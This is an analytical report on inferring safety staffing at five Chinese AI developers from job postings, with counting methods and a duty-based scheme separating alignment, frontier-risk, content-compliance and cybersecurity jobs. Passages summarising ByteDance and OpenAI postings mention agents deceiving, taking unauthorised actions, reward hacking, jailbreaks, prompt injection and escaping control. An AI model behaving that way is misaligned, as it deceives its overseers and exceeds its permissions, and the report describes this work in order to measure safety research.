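# Job postings and team structures as evidence of safety staffing at Chinese AI companies

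## What safety staffing is and what traces it leaves

Safety staffing means the people a company employs to study, test or reduce harm from its AI models, and the authority and computing resources they have. AI companies rarely publish a list of these staff, so outsiders rely on job advertisements, organisation charts, survey answers, online profiles and the author lists of research papers. Researchers have also used these sources to work out companies' chip supplies and commercial plans. The sources are especially relevant to safety in China, where the leading developers have published less about their safety work than their American rivals.

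### The five companies

Two of the five developers are research teams inside very large groups. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, employs well over 100,000 people, and a small part of them work in Seed, the research division that builds its foundation models (large general-purpose models on which other products run). The team that builds the Qwen family of models is also a small part of Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud-computing group similar in size to ByteDance.

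The other three are start-ups. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company backed by the investment firm High-Flyer, builds low-cost language models and a chatbot. It does not disclose its headcount, but *DeepSeek планує подвоїти штат співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) cites press estimates of fewer than 200 people in 2025. Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, grew out of Tsinghua University and builds the GLM models, which it mostly runs on its customers' infrastructure. It had somewhat under a thousand employees in 2025. Moonshot, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as sponsored by Alibaba, builds the Kimi models and assistant and had a few hundred employees in 2025.

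The difference in structure affects what an outsider can learn from job postings. At DeepSeek or Moonshot, nearly every job has something to do with the models. At Alibaba, safety work is split between the Qwen team and the group's own security team, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, has outside experts grade AI companies. Someone who reads only Qwen's postings will miss the security team, but a search of all Alibaba's postings will also turn up many jobs in payment fraud and shop security that have nothing to do with advanced AI.

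### Absent, or only unseen

Western observers see little published work from these companies on the most severe risks. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) found that much of China's technical safety research came from universities and relatively little from the leading companies. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute still found no published safety framework (a document on how a company identifies and handles severe risks) from Zhipu, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

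The companies may have that record because they employ almost nobody to do the work, or because the people who do it don't publish, publish only in Chinese, or report to a regulator instead of the public. Papers alone cannot show which explanation is right, but staffing evidence might, because a company that wants the work done has to find people to do it.

Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) explain in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* that a company has to describe the skills it wants to attract the right applicants, and that the description reveals something about its plans. They collected postings from the five companies and MiniMax in June 2026. They concluded that ByteDance still ran models on Nvidia chips because one of its advertisements asked for expertise in CUDA, Nvidia's programming software. They also concluded that it was looking for alternatives, because a second advertisement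 favoured applicants who knew Chinese-made chips. They could not tell how far along it was because the postings included no figures on computing power.

The same seems likely to hold for safety. Postings can show that a company does a kind of work, but they are much weaker evidence of how much it does. Wu and colleagues' comparison of the six companies covers eight areas, from coding agents to wearable devices, but not safety.

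### Four quantities that people confuse

A sentence such as "the company has ten safety researchers" can refer to several different things, and news reports often slide between them.

The number of people a company is hiring is the easiest staffing figure to observe, but it does not establish how many people work there, as DeepSeek's hiring shows. On 25 June 2026 the company said in a recruitment notice that it planned to at least double the staff of every department, according to AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek plans to at least double staff in all departments* (2026). TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly ramps up hiring as it maps out new growth plans* (2026) put the number of positions in the notice at 33. Wu and colleagues, whose data come from the same week, counted 47 DeepSeek postings. In September the head of a single DeepSeek team, which works on the software that lets a model act as an agent,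 advertised about 150 openings, nearly as many as the whole company's estimated headcount a year earlier.

Most readers want to know headcount, the number of people in safety roles, but companies seldom disclose it. Zhipu is a partial exception. It told the Future of Life Institute that its "Safety Center" had "10+" technical staff, which is only a minimum.

The share of technical staff who work on safety shows how large a safety headcount is relative to the company. Ten people would be 5% of a technical staff of 200 but 0.5% of a technical staff of 2,000. Outsiders often estimate this share from the share of job postings that are in safety, but the two can differ a good deal in a growing company. Suppose a company has 200 technical staff, 4 of whom (2%) work on safety, and advertises 200 technical openings, 10 of which (5%) are in safety. If it fills them all and nobody leaves, 14 of its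 400 technical staff, or 3.5%, will work on safety. The 5% figure therefore overstates the company's safety share both before and after the hiring. If DeepSeek's plan exactly doubled every department, the share of staff in safety would not change, and any department with no staff would still have none.

A safety team's authority and computing power determine what it can accomplish. To try out a safer training method, it has to train models, which takes the same scarce chips the product teams need. It also needs somebody senior to listen when it finds a problem. A large team doesn't necessarily have the authority or the computing power. OpenAI lists several safety teams, yet the Future of Life Institute recommends that the company remove its leaders' ability to override its Safety Advisory Group. The institute also found it unclear who at Google DeepMind, apart from the executives, could halt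 a release. In October 2026, Seed advertised for ten researchers to join a new safety department and promised them resources to match its frontier model research, but it didn't specify an amount (凤凰网, *字节跳动Seed成立AGI安全新部门，全球招募10位研究员*, 2026).

### Four kinds of work and one Chinese word

People doing very different jobs describe their work as "safety".

Alignment researchers try to make a model behave as people intend and stay within set limits. They do most of this work during training, for example by rewarding the model for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones that resemble them.

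Frontier-risk testers look for severe dangers in the most capable models. They test whether a model could give real help to someone building a biological weapon or planning a cyberattack, and whether it could act outside human control.

Content-compliance staff keep a model's output within the country's legal and political rules, and in China this is a substantial job. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes the standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, released in March 2025. Developers must guard against 31 risks, and violations of "core socialist values" head the list. They must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, covering every language and type of content the service offers, and update it at least once a month. A set of sample questions, partly written by a body that helped draft the standard, treats the democratisation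 of Taiwan as a matter of "undermining national unity". A company must meet these standards and file its model with the regulator before it can legally launch the model in China, so it will need people for this work whatever it thinks about advanced AI.

Cybersecurity staff protect the company's systems, model files and user data from intruders. The job existed before language models did, and large groups employ many people in it.

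The boundaries are less clear in practice because the techniques overlap. Compliance staff and frontier-risk testers both do "red-teaming", which means asking a model hostile questions to see whether it gives a bad answer. Zhipu says its Safety Center covers immediate product safety, including classifiers and preventing jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safeguards). The same kind of filter can block instructions for making a nerve agent or a question about Tiananmen. An engineer who builds filters for one of these purposes has skills that carry over to the other, though the purposes have little in common.

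The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", and readers can tell which is meant only from context. Sheehan explains that it can refer to the extreme risks that English speakers usually mean by "AI safety", to the cybersecurity of AI models, or to "content security" on sensitive political topics. Some translators leave the choice open by writing "safety/security", as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* does for the title of a Chinese research report. A job title that contains *anquan* could therefore belong to any of the four kinds of work.

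Context often shows which meaning of *anquan* is intended. A Communist Party document of July 2024 called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. Sheehan concluded that the phrase referred to large-scale threats to the public and had nothing to do with censorship, because it followed passages on food and drug safety and on biosafety in a section about public safety, while the document dealt with AI-generated content elsewhere. Job advertisements can be read the same way, since the duties listed under a title are usually more informative than the title. Alignment also has its own Chinese word, *duiqi* (对齐). The headline of 财经网's *字节跳动Seed单独设立大模型安全与对齐部门* (2026), on the new department at Seed, lists *anquan* and *duiqi* separately.

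### What each trace can show

Five kinds of trace are open to an outsider. At best, each can establish the following:

- **Postings:** on a given date, the company wanted somebody to do the tasks described.
- **Organisation charts and internal announcements:** a unit exists, a named person runs it, and that person reports to another named person.
- **Company disclosures:** the company was willing to put a particular statement about its teams on record, now and then with a number.
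- **Staff profiles:** at least this many people say that they hold safety jobs there.
- **Author lists:** these employees finished a piece of safety research and the company let them publish it.

A search for the word "safety" will undercount safety staff, because a researcher who does alignment work inside a general model-training team may leave no trace containing that word. A search for *anquan* will overcount them by including censors and network engineers. An organisation chart comes closest to showing how much authority safety staff have, but an outsider cannot tell from even a short reporting line whether the head of safety has ever delayed a release.

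### Two opposed readings

Some observers expect staffing traces to reveal real work that the papers miss. Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, a podcast episode recorded after a two-week visit in July 2026, makes a good case that foreigners overlook a lot. The host attended the launch of an AI safety hub at Tsinghua University and afterwards could find no English-language coverage of it. He explains the companies' silence by saying that companies and the government in China both regard setting standards as the government's job, so a company that published its own might seem to be overstepping. If he is right, the fact that a company has not published a safety framework is poor evidence that it lacks safety staff. Zhipu's survey answers are consistent with this explanation. The company told the Future of Life Institute that it had an internal plan for keeping very advanced AI under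 control and had not published it because the field was changing too fast. 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance*, a careers guide, names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba's Qwen team among possible employers for safety researchers, and judges that most of the companies on its list have done at least some relevant work.

The sceptics think that the traces mostly reflect legal compliance or publicity. China Media Project argues that the Chinese authorities put political security first when they speak of AI safety, and that Western analysts have mistaken a shared vocabulary for shared concerns. Of the 17 companies that signed a Chinese safety pledge in December 2024, 10 had contributed to the content-heavy standards described above. The newsletter issue *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that measures issued by ten government bodies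 in April 2026 require companies to set up AI ethics committees, so a new committee on an organisation chart may show only that the company obeys the law. The sceptics suspect publicity because, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, none of the Chinese companies that signed the international safety commitments made in Seoul in 2024 had fulfilled them by the following year. A recruitment drive can also serve as advertising. AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) notes that Seed's call for ten researchers came as scrutiny of AI agents was growing in China and the United States.

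Each side concedes something. The podcast's host opens by admitting that Chinese models have weaker safeguards than the leading American ones, and counts the unmet Seoul commitments as a real failure. China Media Project accepts that some of the 31 risks match international standards. The sceptics seem right that most jobs with *anquan* in the title are compliance jobs, because the law creates a steady demand for compliance staff and no comparable demand for alignment researchers. Some of the remaining jobs may still involve alignment research.

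Legal compliance and real safety work can overlap, although much of the dispute is about whether they do. 80,000 Hours points out that a 2025 Chinese governance framework already names loss of human control and the misuse of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as serious threats. If regulators come to require tests for those dangers, the people who run them will be both compliance staff and frontier-risk testers. What a company has its staff test for is therefore more informative than why it hired them. Censorship rules do not easily explain an advertisement that asks for experience in measuring whether a model helps with pathogen design, but they would lead a company to advertise for someone to update a question bank every month.

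## Collecting and counting job advertisements

Nobody appears to have published a count of safety jobs at the five companies, so anyone who wants one has to collect the postings. The usual result is a safety share, which is the number of safety postings divided by all the postings in one snapshot (everything visible on a company's careers site on a single date). The share depends heavily on decisions the collector makes before reading any job description.

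### Finding the right careers sites

The company's own site is the best place to start, because outside job boards can mix up companies. In August 2026, Fast AI Jobs' *Moonshot AI* page listed four open roles, all in New York, but they were at an e-commerce start-up that shares its name with the maker of Kimi.

Large groups have more than one careers site. ByteDance Seed (2026) opened its campus recruitment in April with separate application routes for jobs inside and outside mainland China. ByteDance also has an English-language site for overseas jobs, with advertisements such as *Research Scientist in Code Generation, Seed-PhD Graduates* in San Jose. On Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, a profile in the name of Alibaba's Tongyi Lab links to a careers site for that lab alone. A collector who knew only Alibaba's main careers site could miss it.

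Chinese companies usually separate recruitment of people with work experience (*shehui zhaopin*, 社会招聘, literally "social recruitment") from campus recruitment (*xiaoyuan zhaopin*, 校园招聘), so a full search covers both.

Seed's English and Chinese postings differ. Bloomberg Law's *ByteDance Building Out Artificial Intelligence Team in US* (2026) reported nearly 100 open American roles at Seed in February, including work on "producing international data" for its language models. A collector who read only the English site would learn little about Beijing, and one who read only the Chinese site could miss an opening for a safety researcher in Singapore or San Jose. The collector should therefore record each posting's country and language and report domestic and overseas counts separately.

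### Saving dated copies

Companies take postings down without notice, so the collector needs to save the full text of each one, not just the title, in the original language and with the date of the visit.

Old pages can also stay online. ByteDance Seed's *Top Seed Talent Program*, for doctoral graduates and research interns, has a page for people graduating between September 2025 and August 2026, and an older page at a different address for those graduating a year earlier. A collector who doesn't note these dates could count the programme twice or mistake a finished intake for a current one.

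The number of postings in a snapshot also depends on its date. Caixin's *China's AI Talent Supply Outpaces Demand, Survey Shows* (2025) cites figures from the job platform Maimai, where new AI postings reached a record in September 2025, more than eleven times the level of a year earlier. Bloomberg Law's *DeepSeek's Latest Job Postings Highlight Pivot to Agentic AI* (2026) reported 17 DeepSeek postings in March, and the number had risen to 47 in June. Counts for two companies are comparable only if the collector visited both at about the same time, and a single visit cannot distinguish a lasting pattern from a hiring season. Repeated visits make this easier and also show how long each posting stays up, which helps to identify advertisements that a company leaves open permanently to gather applications.

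### Removing duplicates

The same job often appears several times, once per city, once per language, and again on every outside board that copies it. Job codes help identify these duplicates where a company prints them, as ByteDance does on its overseas site (the San Jose post is A11785B). Where there is no code, the collector has to compare the duties.

Copies on outside job boards are best left out. One Seed job, for a new doctoral graduate to build foundation models for science, appears on at least two boards, as Gravityer's *Research Scientist Graduate, Foundation Models for Science (ByteDance Seed)* and Jobright's *Research Scientist Graduate, Foundation Models for Science (ByteDance Seed)*. Gravityer's copy lists the required experience as "3+ years", which is odd for a graduate job and may be the board's own addition.

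Removing duplicates can also delete advertisements for separate jobs. Microsoft Research Asia's *招聘岗位*, a list of internships in Beijing, has several entries from one networking group that open with the same paragraph about the team but describe different duties. One intern will analyse how different chips and network layouts perform, and another will improve the network performance of a live-video system. A program that compared only the opening lines would merge these jobs, and it would also undercount jobs at safety teams that paste a standard introduction into every advertisement.

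### Recording openings as well as postings

A posting is one advertisement, which can cover several openings, or positions to be filled. Each entry in Microsoft's Beijing list gives the number of openings, sometimes one and sometimes "3-5". DeepSeek's format seems to have no field for this. ResumeGeni's *测试开发工程师(北京/杭州)* (2026), a copy of DeepSeek's advertisement for a software-testing engineer, has fields only for salary (left blank), department, cities and date.

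The two counts can differ greatly. For example, ByteDance Seed advertised for ten safety researchers in a single notice on its careers page. Liu reported in *Chinese AI Unicorn DeepSeek Is on the Hunt for 150 Engineers* that DeepSeek's 150 openings of September 2026 fell into two job categories. *ByteIntern Program* (2026), an entry on the careers site of the Rady School of Management, an American business school, covers ByteDance's whole internship intake across eight kinds of work, from research to game design.

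Denain and Hutcheson (2026) give the same warning about American companies in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, noting that one "Research Engineer" listing might lead to one hire, ten hires or none. The safest practice is to keep a separate column for openings and leave it empty when the company gives no number, because entering "1" would make an unknown look like a measured figure.

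### Epoch AI's snapshot of June 2026

The closest thing to a model for this work is the June 2026 study by Wu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry. The study uses a 23 June snapshot of 1,604 postings from six companies. Cheryl Wu or an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, did all the translations.

Wu and colleagues counted jobs that span several cities in two ways, both reasonable, and their findings on location depend on which one they used. Of the postings that gave a location, 93% named at least one of Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai, and 63% of postings named Beijing. By comparison, about 85% of postings at the leading American developers were in San Francisco. For their map of Chinese cities, Wu and colleagues divided each posting equally among the cities it named. DeepSeek's testing job, open in Hangzhou and Beijing, would therefore count as half a Beijing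 job on the map but as a whole one in the 63% figure.

Missing data can greatly affect findings on experience. American developers asked for 5.5 years of experience on average and Chinese developers for 1.6, but Wu and colleagues counted postings with no stated requirement as zero years. When they kept only postings with an explicit figure, the American average stayed at 5.5 and the Chinese average rose to 3.4. This cut the gap between the countries by about half, from 3.9 years to 2.1. If both Chinese averages come from the same set of postings, fewer than half of those postings stated a figure (1.6 divided by 3.4 is 47%).

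Their chart of individual companies uses another rule. They left out postings with no stated requirement, except campus advertisements, which they counted as requiring zero years. That left 1,258 technical postings across ten companies, four of them American. Where a posting gave a range, they used the lower end, and where the Chinese and English versions both gave a figure, they used the Chinese one. They explain these choices in notes, so readers can see their effects. A safety count needs similar notes because some postings will be too vague to classify, and counting all of those as "not safety" is the same kind of assumption as counting a missing requirement as zero.

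The study does not count safety jobs, and safety is not among the eight areas in which it compares the companies. Its table does not count jobs in those areas either, but marks each company "none" or yes, with one or two sample advertisements for a yes. Wu and colleagues add that a "none" does not prove that a company has no plans in an area, since it may already have a team working on it.

The study came without a download of its 1,604 postings, so readers cannot count the safety jobs among them. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page, which gathers the organisation's data, lists one hiring dataset, updated on 25 November 2026. This daily archive covers postings from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese companies. Unless Epoch AI releases the June data, counting safety jobs at the five companies will require a new snapshot of their postings.

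### CSET's 6.8 million postings

An older form of the method starts from job boards and covers the whole labour market. Gehlhaus, Boisson and colleagues (2022) used it in *China's AI Workforce*, a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Working with the British machine-learning firm AMPLYFI, they collected 10.1 million postings between February and July 2021 from four boards: 51Job, Liepin, CJOL and LinkedIn's Chinese site. To find duplicates, they cut the variable ending off each web address, which left an identifier for the job, and they kept the longest version of each posting. This removed 3.3 million duplicates, a third of the total, and left 6.8 million postings.

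There were too many postings to read individually, so CSET trained a language model to sort them into five categories. The categories came from a list of 54 occupations whose members work in AI or could do so with little retraining. Two categories were technical, one covered product staff, one covered commercial staff, and everything else was "not AI". Annotators labelled about 5,500 postings by hand to train and tune the model, and CSET staff labelled another 485 to test it.

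Gehlhaus and colleagues tuned the model to avoid false positives in the technical categories, which meant it missed some technical jobs. It did worst on product and commercial jobs, where the human annotators had also disagreed most. Some annotators worked from English translations, which may have lost context.

Errors like these could badly distort the count for a rare category such as safety. If 20 of 1,000 postings are safety jobs and a model wrongly flags 2% of the other 980, it adds about 20 false ones and roughly doubles the total. With only six companies, a person can read all 1,604 postings instead, which would take about 53 hours at two minutes each.

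The CSET results also show how much the share of AI jobs depends on the definition. Of the 6.8 million postings, about 31% were for jobs in the AI workforce, broadly defined, and 14% were in the technical categories. About 58,000, or less than 1%, were technical postings that contained an AI keyword, such as "machine learning" or "robotics". The keyword list has no term for safety or alignment, so this study cannot be used to count safety jobs either.

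Gehlhaus and colleagues were frank about what their data could not show:

- They could not be sure that the four boards represented all Chinese boards. Some 95% of the postings came from 51Job, partly because other sites blocked automated collection.
- They made no claims specific to 2021. Every posting was active when they collected it, but the posting dates went back to September 2016.
- They avoided most comparisons with the United States, because their American data covered that country's job boards more fully.

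The second of these is an example of a permanently open advertisement. It is still up after nearly five years, so it is poor evidence that anybody is trying to fill the job now.

PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) found that 6.4% of postings in mainland China listed AI skills in 2025. It notes that postings may give only a partial picture because so much Chinese employment is informal, but this hardly affects researchers at ByteDance or DeepSeek. National datasets are useful for tracking demand across the economy, but careers sites are a better source for a study of five companies.

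### Jobs that never reach a careers site

Even a complete snapshot of job advertisements will miss some safety staff, because companies fill many jobs without advertising them. Nearly 80% of the postings in the CSET study asked for five years of experience or less. Gehlhaus and colleagues suggest that employers fill jobs above that level through internal referrals, recruitment firms and personal networks, and they cite the importance in Chinese business of *guanxi* (关系), relationships of mutual obligation. If they are right, the experienced researcher who sets up a safety team is less likely to appear in the data than the junior staff who join later.

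Teams recruit informally for junior roles too. Alibaba Qwen Team's *[Hiring] Research Intern*, a notice for work on data retrieval, appeared on a personal web page and gave an Alibaba e-mail address for applications. A count of the advertisements on Alibaba's careers sites could easily miss it.

Campus recruitment is a bigger gap, and it matters more in China than in the United States. Campus postings made up nearly 20% of the open engineering roles that Wu and colleagues found at Chinese companies. These advertisements tend to describe a whole programme rather than a particular job. TechNode's *New Alibaba talent program lets top AI recruits choose their own teams* (2025) describes a scheme at Alibaba International, the group's overseas commerce arm, in which candidates choose their projects and teams after passing the interviews. When Alibaba advertises such a scheme, nobody yet knows which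 recruits, if any, will work on safety.

Seed's campus notice of April 2026 lists six research directions: foundation models, visual intelligence, speech, machine-learning systems, applications and robotics. Safety is not among them. This is mild evidence that Seed was not recruiting graduates for a separate safety programme that spring, but a graduate hired under "foundation models" could still do alignment work.

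Job advertisements may also miss outsourced workers. Denain and Hutcheson found 27 openings at xAI for people who label training data, but no dedicated jobs of that kind at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Those three companies also rely on such labour but tend to hire it through contractors or in less visible ways. A Chinese company that paid a contractor to review its model's answers would likewise have no posting for that work.

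Most of these gaps lower the counts of both safety jobs and other jobs. The safety share comes out too low if safety teams use referrals and campus schemes more than other teams do, and too high if they use them less. There seems to be no data on this for the five companies.

### Fixing the denominator

The collector also has to decide which openings to include in the total when calculating the share that are for safety work. At Alibaba, the choice of business unit can greatly change the result. Jiemian's *Alibaba's consumer-facing AI arm launches nearly 1,000-person hiring drive* concerns the Intelligent Information Business Group, which is separate from the Qwen team. Adding the group's openings to Qwen's would lower Qwen's calculated safety share even if its safety hiring stayed the same.

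Sales jobs cause a similar problem. Zhipu advertises for its own sales staff, but Wu and colleagues note that Seed and Qwen may leave sales and marketing to their parent companies. DeepSeek had one sales job among its 47 postings. In the United States, sales and related work made up 31% of Anthropic's open roles in March 2026, according to Denain and Hutcheson. Leaving those roles out would raise any research team's share of the total by almost half.

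An invented example shows how these decisions combine. A careers site has 200 entries on one day, and ten describe safety work. Those ten advertise only four jobs. One appears in Chinese and English for each of three cities, another appears twice, and the other two appear once each. The remaining 190 entries include 34 duplicates, all for technical jobs, and 80 jobs in sales, law and administration.

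| What the collector counts | Safety postings | All postings counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every entry | 10 | 200 | 5% |
| Technical entries, duplicates kept | 10 | 120 | 8.3% |
| All jobs, duplicates removed | 4 | 160 | 2.5% |
| Technical jobs, duplicates removed | 4 | 80 | 5% |

A critic of the company could publish 2.5% and an admirer 8.3%, and both would have counted correctly. Doing no cleaning gives the same 5% as removing both duplicates and non-technical jobs, but only because two errors happen to cancel out.

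Researchers should always remove duplicate advertisements, since they don't represent additional jobs. The safety share in this example is therefore 2.5%. Researchers should also report the 5% share among technical jobs, labelled separately, which is fairer for comparing a start-up that sells its own products with a research division that does not.

Counting openings instead of postings would change the result again. If one of the four safety postings were for ten people, as Seed's notice is, and every other posting were for one, safety would account for 13 of 169 openings, or 7.7%. It is doubtful that every other posting is for one person, because other teams also use one advertisement to hire many people.

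The raw counts should accompany any percentage, especially for the start-ups. DeepSeek had 47 postings in total, so a single safety advertisement would raise its share from 0% to about 2%.

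## Telling alignment jobs from content-compliance and cybersecurity jobs

A company's safety share also depends on which postings the collector counts as safety jobs, and titles don't reliably identify them. ByteDance has used "red team" both for people who put hostile questions to language models and for people who break into computer networks. It has also advertised work on shaping a model's behaviour under titles that don't mention safety. Sorting postings by the work they describe is more reliable than sorting them by title.

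### A sorting scheme based on duties

Five questions are usually enough: what the hire will study, which models the work concerns, at what stage of training it happens, what skills the company asks for, and which team the hire will join. The typical answers are:

| | Alignment | Frontier risk | Content compliance | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | Whether a model deceives, cheats or oversteps its instructions | Whether a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks, or escape control | Whether a model's output breaks the law or the company's content rules | Whether intruders can reach systems, data or model files |
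| **Models** | Models in development | The most capable models | Models in public products, or about to be | Any model, plus ordinary software and networks |
| **Stage** | Mostly post-training | Before release, with checks afterwards | Data preparation, then before and after launch | Mostly after deployment |
| **Skills** | Reinforcement learning, running training experiments | Biology, chemistry or hacking, and test design | Law, policy, languages, moderation | Breaking into systems, finding software flaws |
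| **Usual team** | Model research | Model research or preparedness | Operations, legal, trust and safety | Security |

In post-training, developers use examples and rewards to shape the behaviour of a model that has already learned from a large amount of text.

The collector should classify a posting mainly by the duties it lists. The required skills are a useful check, because a company that wants someone to retrain a model has to ask for people who can write training code. Team names are weaker evidence, since companies rename and merge teams. If the duties belong to two kinds of work, the collector should record both. If they are too vague to sort, the collector should mark the posting as doubtful and copy the sentence that caused the doubt, so that another reader can judge it independently.

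Some jobs that involve both AI and safety belong in none of the four columns because they use AI to reduce harm from other sources. TikTok's *Research Scientist Graduate*, a trust-and-safety job in Seattle, involves building image and language models that catch posts breaking the platform's rules. It is an AI research job, but it reduces harm from users' posts, so it isn't safety staffing in the sense used here.

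### Terms that mislead

- ***Duiqi*** (对齐), "alignment", often refers to routine post-training. Baidu, the search company, puts "alignment optimization" in a list of ordinary duties for a language-model engineer. ByteDance Seed describes an "Alignment team" whose work includes teaching models to follow instructions and training them on human feedback. That team might reduce harm, but the description doesn't mention any.
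- ***Anquan*** (安全) causes trouble even in official titles. The national standard on generative AI has an English title of its own, SAMR's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), SAMR being China's market regulator. The translation of the same document is CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025).
- **"Red teaming"** has a third meaning besides attacks on networks and hostile questions to a model: looking for things a model does badly. ByteDance's *Research Scientist* (2025), a model-evaluation job at Seed, includes red-teaming "to identify model limitations", alongside designing new capability tests.
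- **"Responsible AI"** is a label for anything from fairness and privacy to research on controlling agents.
- **"Trust and safety"** is what internet companies call the work of keeping harmful content and abusive users off their platforms. It is older than chatbots: ByteDance's *Threat Analyst* (2020) was a trust-and-safety job about threats to its platforms.
- **"Safety training"** in an English posting may mean training a model to behave safely. In Chinese, *anquan peixun* (安全培训) means training people. The phrase heads a clause on the workers who label data in SAMR's *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025). Training a model is *xunlian* (训练).

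### Ten ByteDance jobs

ByteDance publishes enough detail in English to test the scheme. The ten jobs below all have a safety-related word in the title or team name.

ByteDance's 2026 posting for researchers in Seed's Alignment & Preparedness team is the easiest to classify. The hires would do alignment work on models still in training, using reinforcement learning (training by reward) to make agents less prone to deception, unauthorised actions and "reward hacking" (earning the reward without doing the task properly). They would also teach agents to check that they have permission and to stop when necessary. Their frontier-risk work would be testing, with specialists in each field, for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

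Other duties in the same posting are closer to cybersecurity. The team will build automated attacks to harden models against jailbreaks and prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material a model reads). It will also monitor agents and build permission controls, a familiar security tool. But the monitoring extends to the models' written reasoning and internal representations, which ordinary security staff don't study. The qualifications also fit a research job. ByteDance requires experience training or evaluating models and prefers applicants who have worked on problems such as scalable oversight, which means supervising models on tasks that people cannot easily check.

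The ByteDance job closely resembles OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations*, in which the hire also creates training environments for safer agents and turns real failures into training material. If the OpenAI job counts as safety research, ByteDance's should too. Some of the resemblance may come from the two companies competing for the same applicants, so the resemblance is better evidence of what ByteDance wants to do than of what it has done.

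The Seed Responsible AI research scientist is harder to place. ByteDance's 2025 posting has three duties:

- Developing advanced AI technologies, particularly foundation models and agents. This is capability work.
- Research to make AI "more reliable, safe, and trustworthy". It could be alignment, but it could equally be about factual errors or software faults.
- Contributing to products "with regards to AI safety and AI ethics". Building a content filter would fit this description.

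ByteDance asked for experience in machine learning and preferred winners of programming contests, but it didn't ask for a background in safety. The role was open again in San Jose in June 2026 under the title *Research Scientist*, with the same three duties.

An internship on the same team gives a little more evidence. ByteDance's *Research Scientist Intern (Seed Responsible AI)*, from May 2026, requires a strong research background in at least one of model training, interpretability (the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour), agents, reinforcement learning, or the safety of models and agents. So the team does want safety researchers, but someone who has only worked on making models more capable could also qualify. Both jobs are probably alignment jobs, but a careful collector would mark them doubtful.

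In 2025 ByteDance advertised for a model safety analyst on a team that supplies data for training language models. The analyst would follow research on AI safety, design safety evaluations, analyse the results and pass them to the people who build the models and products. The rest of the posting suggests a content safety job, though these duties alone could also describe frontier-risk testing. The suggested degrees include journalism, law, international relations and regional studies, and the preferred experience is in AI safety, trust and safety, or risk management. ByteDance warns applicants that they may see hate speech, self-harm, violence and material concerning child safety. It does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, and it does not require the analyst to be able to train a model.

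This is best classed as content compliance, if that category includes a company's own content rules as well as the law. A September 2026 version, ByteDance's *Model Safety Analyst*, supports this, because its team's work includes refining policy to ensure "compliance with global and regional standards".

ByteDance also has senior and intern versions of this role. The *Senior Model Safety Analyst*, in Singapore, belongs to the Global Operations team, another sign that it is not a research post. ByteDance required excellent Mandarin and English for the senior job and preferred at least five years' experience. The intern helps with evaluations and safety data for at least three months. A keyword search would find three safety jobs here, none clearly about alignment or frontier risk.

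ByteDance's *Model Red-teaming Analyst*, also in Singapore, is the hardest of the ten to classify. The analyst would run projects with academics and outside testers to find weaknesses in models that handle several kinds of media. The findings would feed into "model alignment techniques" as well as product safety. ByteDance prefers applicants who have read alignment research and know about the safety problems of "frontier AI systems and high-capability models", which is unusual language for a content job.

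On the other hand, the posting mentions frontier systems only in a preferred qualification, which covers what applicants know rather than what they will test. The duties don't specify which dangers to look for, and the content warning is the same as the safety analyst's. The posting fits content compliance slightly better than frontier risk, though one line about testing whether models help with pathogens or hacking would change that.

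The platform trust-and-safety job is easier to classify, although it too involves red-teaming. ByteDance's AI Content Red Team sits in the Trust & Safety organisation and attacks the company's generative products to find failures before and after launch. Its members investigate jailbreaks and other tricks "relevant to content safety", write up how to reproduce them, and check that other teams have fixed them. Applicants need three years in trust and safety, cybersecurity or adversarial testing. The work is content compliance applied to AI models, and it belongs in a broad count of safety staff. The video-policy job at TikTok does not, because it involves making sure that human reviewers and automated systems apply the platform's rules to users' posts.

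The last two jobs are in cybersecurity. ByteDance's *Red Team Engineer Graduate (Security Assurance)* would imitate real attackers against the company's infrastructure and applications, and ByteDance prefers people who have found software flaws or competed in hacking contests. The duties don't involve language models. ByteDance's *Research Scientist Graduate (Security-Flow)* (2026) would work mainly on language models, in a team called "AI safety and security". But ByteDance's examples of threats are prompt injection and leaks of private information, and most of the other duties are security assessments, advice to clients and staff training. The research overlaps with the Alignment & Preparedness team's work on hostile inputs, but its purpose is to protect products and data.

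Of these ten jobs, one is clearly alignment and frontier-risk work, two probably are alignment, one is about as likely to be alignment as not, four are content compliance and two are cybersecurity. A strict count finds one alignment or frontier-risk job, a generous count finds four, and a keyword search finds all ten. Because the ten are not a snapshot, they can't be used to calculate the share of jobs that are in safety, but they show why anyone collecting postings should publish both a low and a high figure.

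### Why Chinese law creates safety jobs

The steady demand for compliance staff comes from a few specific rules. In July 2023 seven government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which took effect that August and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 4 forbids content that incites subversion or separatism, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, is violent or pornographic, or is false and harmful. It also requires companies to take steps to prevent discrimination when they design algorithms, choose training data, and build and improve models. Compliance work can therefore start well before launch, so the stage of development a job covers isn't enough to show whether it is a compliance job or an alignment job.

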